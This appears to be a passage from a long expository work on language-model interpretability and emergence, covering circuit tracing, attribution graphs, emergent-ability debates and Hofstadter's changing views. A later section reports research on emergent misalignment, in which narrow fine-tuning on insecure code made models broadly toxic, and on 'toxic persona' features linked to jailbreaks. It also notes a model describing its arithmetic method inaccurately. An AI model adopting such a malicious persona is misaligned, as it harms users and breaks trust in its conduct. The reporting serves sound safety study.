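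Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a more complicated behaviour in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task is to work out who receives something. For example, the correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object.

They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one head sends to a chosen part of the model and leaves its other effects alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. They found a circuit of 26 heads that works roughly as follows:

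1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and where.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads pick up this information and steer later heads away from "John". (The S stands for subject.)
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Patching can show that a head matters but not what it does, so the researchers separately tested whether the heads did what their labels described. They calculated which tokens each name mover head would favour if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

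Induction heads take part in step 1, but here the model uses their output mainly to mark the position of the first "John". So a label based on what a part does in one task may not fully describe what it does in another. Wang and colleagues also found two heads that make the right answer less likely, perhaps because this reduces the penalty when the model is wrong.

To check the whole circuit, they used logits, the scores that a transformer gives to tokens before turning them into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. GPT-2 small's average difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. They then applied three criteria:

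- Faithfulness means that the circuit does the task about as well without the other heads. With their activations held at averages, the difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original.
- Completeness means that nothing important is missing. If it holds, removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model should affect both equally.
- Minimality means that every head in the circuit contributes. Each accounted for at least 1% of the original difference in some test.

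Completeness is the hardest to establish. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one, the circuit is perfectly faithful, but removing that copy breaks the circuit but not the model. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the model's logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. After they added eight of these backup heads, the circuit passed completeness tests that removed random sets of heads or whole types of head. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, removing some of them left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, almost as much as the model's entire original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as theirs, so faithfulness alone is weak evidence of completeness.

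Because the circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle should confuse the model. With this addition, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This was a successful prediction about new inputs, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit. They also left out the ordinary neurons, and the model couldn't do the task at all when they removed every layer of neurons after the first.

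Researchers have continued to study this circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small has an accuracy of only 79.7% on such sentences, presumably because the sentences or the scoring differed. An explanation of how the model gets the answer right does not account for those failures.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that researchers often patch one part at a time and then assume its effect stays the same when other parts change. Suppose a score of 4 falls to 3 when an experimenter changes either part A or part B alone. Changing both might give 2, if the effects add up, or 0, if each part partly makes up for the loss of the other. Patching them one at a time can't distinguish these cases.

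The problem gets worse with more parts. A formula with two variables and terms up to the third power has 10 coefficients. In an idealized case, patching one part at a time can determine only 7 combinations of those coefficients, one for the constant and three for each part. With five parts, it can determine 16 out of 56. The problem was slightly less severe in real models, because their activations are less regular, but the evidence about interactions between parts was usually weak.

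The assumption held up well for the indirect-object circuit. Kadu and colleagues changed an S-inhibition head and measured whether a name mover head still had the same effect on the answer. In the typical run, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its usual size. They call the result exploratory, partly because the comparison with control heads was unresolved.

The circuit is now so well known that it is a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the published circuit, including the heads' names and roles. GPT-5 credits the work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

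### Drawing a graph for one prompt

A whole attention head is a large unit to study, and it can do different things on different text. Studying smaller units means dealing with the layers of neurons that Wang and colleagues left out. Sparse autoencoders can list the features present at a layer, but they don't show how the neurons compute new features from old ones. To show this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, using only a few active features at a time.

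Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. If a_j is the list of features at layer j, the prediction for the neurons' output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a_1 + W_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ,

where W_(j→ℓ) holds the weights from layer j's features to layer ℓ. The method then has five steps:

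1. Replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's features. The result is a replacement model.
2. Choose one prompt. Fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed, and add error terms for whatever the features miss.
3. Draw a graph with a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output. Connect two nodes with a strength equal to the activation of the earlier one times the weight between them.
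4. Remove nodes and connections with little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.
5. Suppress or boost groups of features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of the effects on it. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 from a "say a capital" feature, and 0.2 from an error term. Its total input is 2.0, and the "Texas" feature accounts for 60% of it.

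With the error terms included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so evidence that the graph is right has to come from the experiments in step 5.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to many layers, produce shorter graphs, with an average path of 2.3 steps compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders at each layer. On a prompt about capitals, separate transcoders gave a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" over several layers, the graph hides this.

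### Dallas, a rabbit and 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized the answer from a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

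In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin", but "Dallas" features also connected directly to "Austin". To test the route through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state features should not have produced California's capital.

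Lindsey and colleagues also prompted the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the model produces one token at a time and could have left the choice of rhyme until the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Suppressing them at other positions had no effect. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

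This is strong evidence that the model plans, in the sense that its representation of a later word affects the words before it. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, so this doesn't show that the model always plans. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words.

The model computes 36 + 59 along several paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another looks up the last digit, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features for the 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. They warn against interpreting the exact number too closely, because suppressing the features for the 9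 gave 91 rather than 92.

The lookup features are necessary for a reason similar to why exclusive-or requires hidden units. A feature that detected "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each number contributes separately to the feature's input, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, the input for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must be too, and the feature would respond to a wrong sum.

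When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the standard school method, but it doesn't match the graph. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, a model's description of its own method can be wrong even when its answer is right and it has no reason to mislead anyone.

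The lookup feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. Someone who knew only the graph for 36 + 59 could have predicted that change, so in this case the explanation carried over to a very different prompt.

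### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, but say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues give more detailed figures, mostly for a smaller model with 18 layers. Without error terms, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest prompts and any that the original got wrong. It missed about 11.5% of the variation in the neurons' outputs, compared with 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

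Errors accumulate along a path, so the long chains that would explain the most are the least reliable. On average, features and input tokens accounted for 80% of the input to the important nodes in a graph, and error terms for the rest. But only 61% of the influence on the output came along paths that started at the prompt rather than at an error term. This is about what one would expect from two steps that each keep 80%, which together keep 64%. Similarly, one layer after a feature was changed, the effects in the replacement model and the original were much the same, but they diverged over further layers.

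A more basic failure is that the graphs don't show why a model attends to a particular word, because the method treats attention patterns as given. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", an induction head should supply "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to "Sally" in the output, not why the model attended to it, which older methods could explain. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, a graph may show that the model copied the letter B from beside the right answer but not how it identified that answer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, report that later work made progress on attention, but that the resulting circuits are still not usually simple.

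The experiments have limits too. In one, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave synonyms of "small" in English, French and Chinese. This suggests that the model uses part of the same mechanism for all three languages. However, they had to set the new features to six times their normal strength, so the doubt about the exaggerated Golden Gate Bridge feature also applies here.

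Attribution graphs are slow to read because they often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, even after researchers remove the less important parts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way for language models to label and group the features automatically. The method produces useful summaries, but it ignores where features are in the text and how they influence one another, which a person would check. The tests covered only one model and a limited set of tasks.

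Anthropic released open tools for making these graphs, and other researchers soon used them or built their own. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) built its circuits with an open tool, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes both pictures and text, though human experts still had to derive the final circuits. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) graphs only the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason. This gives researchers less to explain, but they must take the base model's own computation as given.

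*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the graphs to models that generate images. One experiment tested whether changing a model's features could stop it from giving an object its usual colour when the prompt asked for another. In one of the models, changing the features chosen from the graph worked better than changing features that were merely active at the same time, but it still ruined a third of the objects, so the graph was far from a precise guide to what to change.

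### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI raise a more general objection to attribution graphs, which is that a circuit made of transcoder features may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features and not only the model's own mechanism. They therefore trained transformers that would be easier to read directly. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to 0. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

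The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the model was fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

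The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
3. A positive signal produces a double mark, and a negative signal produces a single one.

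A second circuit decides whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This suggests two ways to fool it. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a simple list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list is 20 tokens long, its average is also 0.1, and the model predicts only one closing bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake by raising the average for a simple list.

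Both tricks worked on the full model. More surprisingly, making the list longer also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests they may count brackets in a similar way. This is a better result on the prediction test than the confusing sentence about Mary, because the circuit shows why the list's length should matter.

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits in detail, with about a day's work on each, for tasks they chose because they looked simple. The bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of its model, not counting further parts they left out of their description. They doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports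 that many of the surviving ones have a recognizable role, far more than in ordinary models.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models, and have had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

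The researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two to work in parallel, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on where Python needs a colon had a weaker effect. To reduce the computation required, they suggest training a bridged model only on text that matters for safety, such as examples of deception, which would leave the rest of the ordinary model unexplained.

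## Abilities and behaviours that nobody planned, 2018–2026

Researchers who trace a circuit start from something they have already seen a model do, such as closing a quotation mark. Builders also want to know what a model will do before they train it. They can forecast its average error at predicting text quite well, because the error falls along a smooth curve as models grow. They find it much harder to predict which new tasks a model will manage at a given level of error, or how it will behave after a little more training.

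### Abilities that appear as models grow

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On such a task, small models do no better than guessing, so anyone who extends their results to larger sizes will predict more guessing. The team collected dozens of cases from earlier research. In many of them, the prompt contained a few solved examples and a new question, and the model had to answer without further training. Some abilities appeared much later than others:

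| Task | Model | Parameters | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often believe something false | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

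GPT-3's builders had tried the last of these tasks, and even their largest model did no better than chance. They suspected that the cause was its design, which predicts text from left to right, and suggested training a model that reads in both directions. PaLM later succeeded with the same left-to-right design simply by being larger, so GPT-3's builders had misjudged what their model lacked.

Some techniques also help only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a maths problem helped only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved much larger ones. A researcher who tried either technique only on a small model would have had good reason to drop it.

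The thresholds aren't fixed, however. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be part of the reason. So a table like this one records when particular models first succeeded, and a builder can't use it to predict what a new model of a given size will do.

### Getting every token right

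In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability

p^L.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

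| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Suppose a test marks a ten-token answer correct only if every token is right, and errors are independent. Raising the accuracy per token from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five mistakes expected in each answer but adds only 11 percentage points to the score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes half as many mistakes and adds 49 points. A small test makes the improvement look even more sudden. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it will usually seem unable to do the task at all.

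Some published figures fit this account quite well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters that got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the chance of getting one digit right is the cube root of the score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. With each doubling in size, the score for whole answers rose three times as fast above 13 billion parameters as below, while the chance of getting a digit right rose about a third more slowly. Digits aren't really independent, because one missed carry can spoil several of them, and Schaeffer and his co-authors accept that their formula is an approximation.

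"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It used four models from the GPT-3 family, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger, but when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

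Next, they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and used a score its creators had proposed for how sudden an improvement is. Leaving aside its sign, the score is

(highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step from one size to the next).

If four models of increasing size get 1%, 2%, 3% and 80%, the range is 79 points and the typical step is 1 point, so dividing the first by the second gives a score of 79. If they get 2%, 28%, 54% and 80%, every step is 26 points and the score is 3. At most 5 of the 39 preferred ways of marking BIG-Bench tasks showed signs of emergence. In a separate list of cases that people had labelled by hand, over 92% used one of two all-or-nothing marks (an exact match with the right answer, or the top choice on a multiple-choice question). Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced a jump in small image networks that nobody had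 described as having emergent abilities, by choosing a sharp enough measure.

### What the reply leaves standing

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models got larger, they gave the right answers steadily more probability, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they said this didn't let them predict the model size at which scores would rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to get a long answer completely right.

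For multiple choice, Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The jumps they checked then disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Suppose each question on a test has four options, and each letter is correct equally often. A model that is always certain of A scores 0 when A is right and 1 + 1 = 2 when it is wrong, averaging 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The second model has half the error, but both are only guessing. A smooth curve may therefore start with small models becoming less overconfident, and only later reflect an ability to answer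 the questions.

Du and colleagues, who made this objection, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that abilities appear when the prediction error falls to "a certain tipping point", and that this tipping point remains when continuous measures are used. Builders can forecast a larger model's error quite accurately, but they can't use that forecast to tell when an ability will first appear, because nobody knows where the tipping point for a task is until some model has passed it.

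The same review also reports a different explanation from Sheng Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning. In-context learning is the use of information in the prompt, and induction heads may help with it. If larger models are simply better at using the solved examples in a prompt, many of the abilities that surprised researchers may have the same cause.

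On the evidence so far, the way answers are scored explains much of the sudden improvement in arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers, but probably not all of it in other tasks. Whether scoring is the cause matters less to users than to theorists. A program with one wrong token in ten usually doesn't run, so raising per-token accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95 can make a useless assistant useful, even if that accuracy rises smoothly.

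Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying there was no evidence that the whole was greater than the sum of its parts. Smooth improvement doesn't establish that conclusion. The temperature of a gas, for example, rises smoothly with heating, even though no single molecule has a temperature. Weak emergence concerns how a property depends on the parts and how hard it is to foresee, and neither requires a sudden jump.

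### A stricter test for emergence

Krakauer and his co-authors think both sides of the dispute have been looking in the wrong place. One of them is Melanie Mitchell, who built Copycat with Hofstadter. In their view, a surprising or sudden score is not evidence of emergence by itself. Researchers should also find new high-level variables inside the network that explain or predict what it does without reference to individual weights, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. They say that at least some of these conditions typically hold in cases of emergence:

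- Adding more parts leads to a new organization with a simpler description.
- A rapid change, such as freezing, produces such an organization.
- The system uses a compressed version of what it has taken in.
- It develops a new "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities.
- What it learned for one task helps with different ones.

This is close to Berenstain's proposal that an emergent state must have a short description, and it rules out some dramatic jumps in performance as emergent. For example, a program that lacks its final loop fails completely and then works as soon as someone adds the loop, but nobody would call the result emergent.

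The team also distinguishes two sources of complexity. In what they call "knowledge-out", simple parts following simple rules produce something new, as when the atoms in a quartz crystal produce an electric charge when squeezed, although nobody designed or trained them to. Language models are "knowledge-in", because training adjusts every weight to fit a huge body of text that already contains facts, arguments and worked sums. The more of an ability the text contains, the less the network has to organize by itself. Good test results can't show whether a model has found a compact method or stored a very large number of special cases, so someone has to examine the network's internal workings.

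Krakauer and colleagues' main example of someone doing so is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues found that its activations encoded which pieces were on which squares. Krakauer's team regards this as a possible case of emergence through compression but considers the evidence incomplete. A later study described the network's representation of the board as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compact than Li's finding suggested. Krakauer's team also calls the evidence that the network uses this representation weak. That seems a little harsh, because Li's team had edited the representation and found that the predicted moves changed to match.

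The networks that add numbers round a circle, which Krakauer and colleagues don't discuss, are probably a better example, because a handful of waves is enough to predict their answers. Nobody has a comparable description of a whole language model.

Even if someone found such variables, Krakauer and colleagues would call the result emergent capability, not emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far better than people, but it can't adapt its method for square roots to a new problem. They reserve "intelligence" for doing more with less, as when physicists use the same inverse-square law for gravity and electricity. As of 2025, they considered this kind of intelligence unproven in language models. Higher scores alone wouldn't change their minds, and the test is so demanding that people might fail it too if scientists first had to identify the variables in their brains.

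### Insecure code and bad behaviour

A model can also surprise its builders without a change in size. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned well-behaved models, training them further on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the fine-tuned models wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and troubling answers to general questions. Betley's team named this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

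The researchers ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the examples presented as educational didn't have it either, so the insecure code alone was not enough. This suggests that the model picked up something about the kind of assistant that would write insecure code for no good reason.

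Surveyed experts failed to predict that training a model to misbehave on a narrow task can make it misbehave generally, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. The paper also found that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution.

A small calculation suggests why it might be. The effect appears even when fine-tuning is limited to a "rank-1 adapter", which changes one weight matrix W to

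W + uvᵀ,

where u and v are lists of numbers. For an input x, this changes the layer's output by (v · x)u. The adapter can therefore add only one direction, u, in an amount that depends on how well x matches v. If u makes the model write like a careless or malicious assistant, adding it everywhere will reduce the error on the insecure code. To add it only for code, training must also find a v that matches code and nothing else. The examples contain nothing but code, so the error gives training no reason to do this.

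### Finding the persona afterwards

The calculation assumes that the model already has a suitable direction u. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the model's features, then tested which ones pushed the original model towards misaligned answers when strengthened. Feature number 10 had the strongest effect. The training documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a different character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

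Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. The researchers made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening single features. They could also bring misaligned models back almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination. If they are right, the models had already learned to imitate such characters from ordinary text, and fine-tuning made them more likely to do so.

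A persona feature is a good candidate for the kind of variable Krakauer and colleagues ask for, since changing a single number changes a model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects. But a full explanation also requires knowing when fine-tuning will strengthen the feature. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, and finds that the behaviour depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from the lengths of the answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

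It is also uncertain how far the same explanation applies to different models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that researchers had already found similar directions for misalignment in separately fine-tuned models and used this similarity to suppress the behaviour across models. That earlier work did not establish whether the same components produce the behaviour in each model.

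Even the rates of misalignment are hard to compare, because they depend on the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. Suppose a judge scores ten answers from 0 to 100 for good behaviour, and two score below 30 and three more between 30 and 50. The rate of misalignment is 20% if the cutoff is 30, and 50% if it is 50. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that changing the judge or the cutoff makes a substantial difference. It also says that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

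The persona account is a promising explanation, but researchers found it only after a model misbehaved. They had the autoencoder method before they knew about emergent misalignment, but no particular reason to look at feature number 10. They can now check that feature in the next model they fine-tune, which is progress on the prediction test.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

Few people revised their expectations of AI as publicly as Hofstadter. In January 2018 he still thought that machines were nowhere near understanding language. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (Hofstadter, 2018), he tested Google Translate on a short passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". The French word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't distinguish the two owners. A human translator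 would see that the contrast between them was the point and add words to preserve it.

Hofstadter didn't think more data would help. He wrote that the network contained statistics relating words to other words, and that nobody was trying to create "internal structures that could be thought of as ideas". He repeated that a machine could understand language in principle, but he believed and fervently hoped that this was still extremely far away.

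In a lecture the same year, Geoffrey Hinton took nearly the opposite view. According to an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026), he said that a system works much better if nobody builds linguistic knowledge into it. He added that the system still ends up with plenty of such knowledge, but that it "wasn't put in by people".

Hinton's view fits *Gödel, Escher, Bach* better than Hofstadter's does. In the book, symbols emerged in the ant colony Aunt Hillary without anyone putting them there. Training could likewise have created ideas in Google's program even though the engineers weren't trying to create any. The program failed Hofstadter's tests, which was good evidence that it understood very little. His broader claim about bigger databases was a guess about what could emerge, and later models trained on far more text proved it wrong, at least about performance.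 Researchers have since found features in language models that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in several languages, which goes beyond relating words to other words.

Douglas Hofstadter had been uneasy about AI for years, and had once told a room of Google engineers that it terrified him. But as late as 2022, he argued that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its answers. By 2023 he had changed his mind, and he explained why to the podcast host Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*. As a teenager he had learned how rigid computers were, and he had expected it to take hundreds of years for one to come close to a human mind. He had never imagined that one might surpass it. Now he thought this could happen in five years or in twenty, and said that his most basic beliefs were collapsing. He found this terrifying and said he thought about it practically all the time.

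His standard for meaning had hardly changed since *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the world. He told Kim that chatbots' words now did this to a great extent, although he had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew how far along it we were. The step from thinking to consciousness is the weakest, since people disagree about whether thinking requires consciousness.

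He was most surprised that language models are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through the layers in only one direction. He had long explained the self as a "strange loop", in which a system's picture of itself feeds back into what it does, and he had not expected deep thinking to come from a network without loops. A language model is feed-forward while it computes a single token, but it then adds that token to its input and runs again, so what it has written affects what it computes next. This is a kind of loop, though it runs through the text rather than directly between the units.

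Hofstadter has remained critical of language models. In a July 2023 essay quoted in The Decoder (2023), he warned against treating systems that have experienced nothing but text as reliable authorities on the world. He was harsher in a letter to a reader who believed that chatbots had become conscious, which appears in Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*. He found the chatbots' statements about their own awareness glib and empty, and thought they echoed science fiction from the training text. He was judging one kind of writing and not everything the models can do, so this isn't quite a return to his 2018 position, but it fits awkwardly with the slope he had described to Kim, on which coherent language was evidence of thought.

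In June 2025 Hofstadter told Horgan that AI as a whole still frightened him (Horgan, 2025, *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*). Around 1993 he had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether intelligent machines would count as humanity's descendants. He later changed the year to 2093, and by 2025 was wondering about 2033. He also said that his strange-loop theory still explained consciousness and the self.

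The central idea of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that fluent and flexible behaviour can arise from parts that are neither fluent nor flexible, has held up well. Language models are the most impressive artificial example so far, whether or not they have minds. Hofstadter's views on what such a system would need have held up less well, because the models learned to use language fluently without hand-made concepts like those in his program Copycat, and without the kind of loop he expected.

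Hofstadter told Kim that the success of language models made him wonder whether the human mind was less "impenetrably complex" than he had believed. This doesn't quite follow, because a fairly simple training procedure may still produce an extremely complicated network. With enough text and computing power, such a procedure can produce fluent language and much of what people use it for, but researchers who know every step of it have needed years to explain small parts of the trained network.

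## How far understanding can reach, 2017–2026

Progress may be slow simply because the research is young, or it may be slow because most of what a large network does has no explanation short enough for a person to use. Since 2017 several researchers have argued for something close to the second view. People can record and change every part of an artificial network, which they can't do with a brain. This is a common reply to these researchers, but it is weaker than it looks, because one of the best-known warnings comes from a study of a machine that allowed the same access.

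### A chip with a Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate it, record every transistor and disable any of them while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

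They also knew what a good answer would look like, but none of the methods recovered it. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic. Electrical engineering students learn how transistors make up logic gates, how gates make up adders, and how adders fit into that unit.

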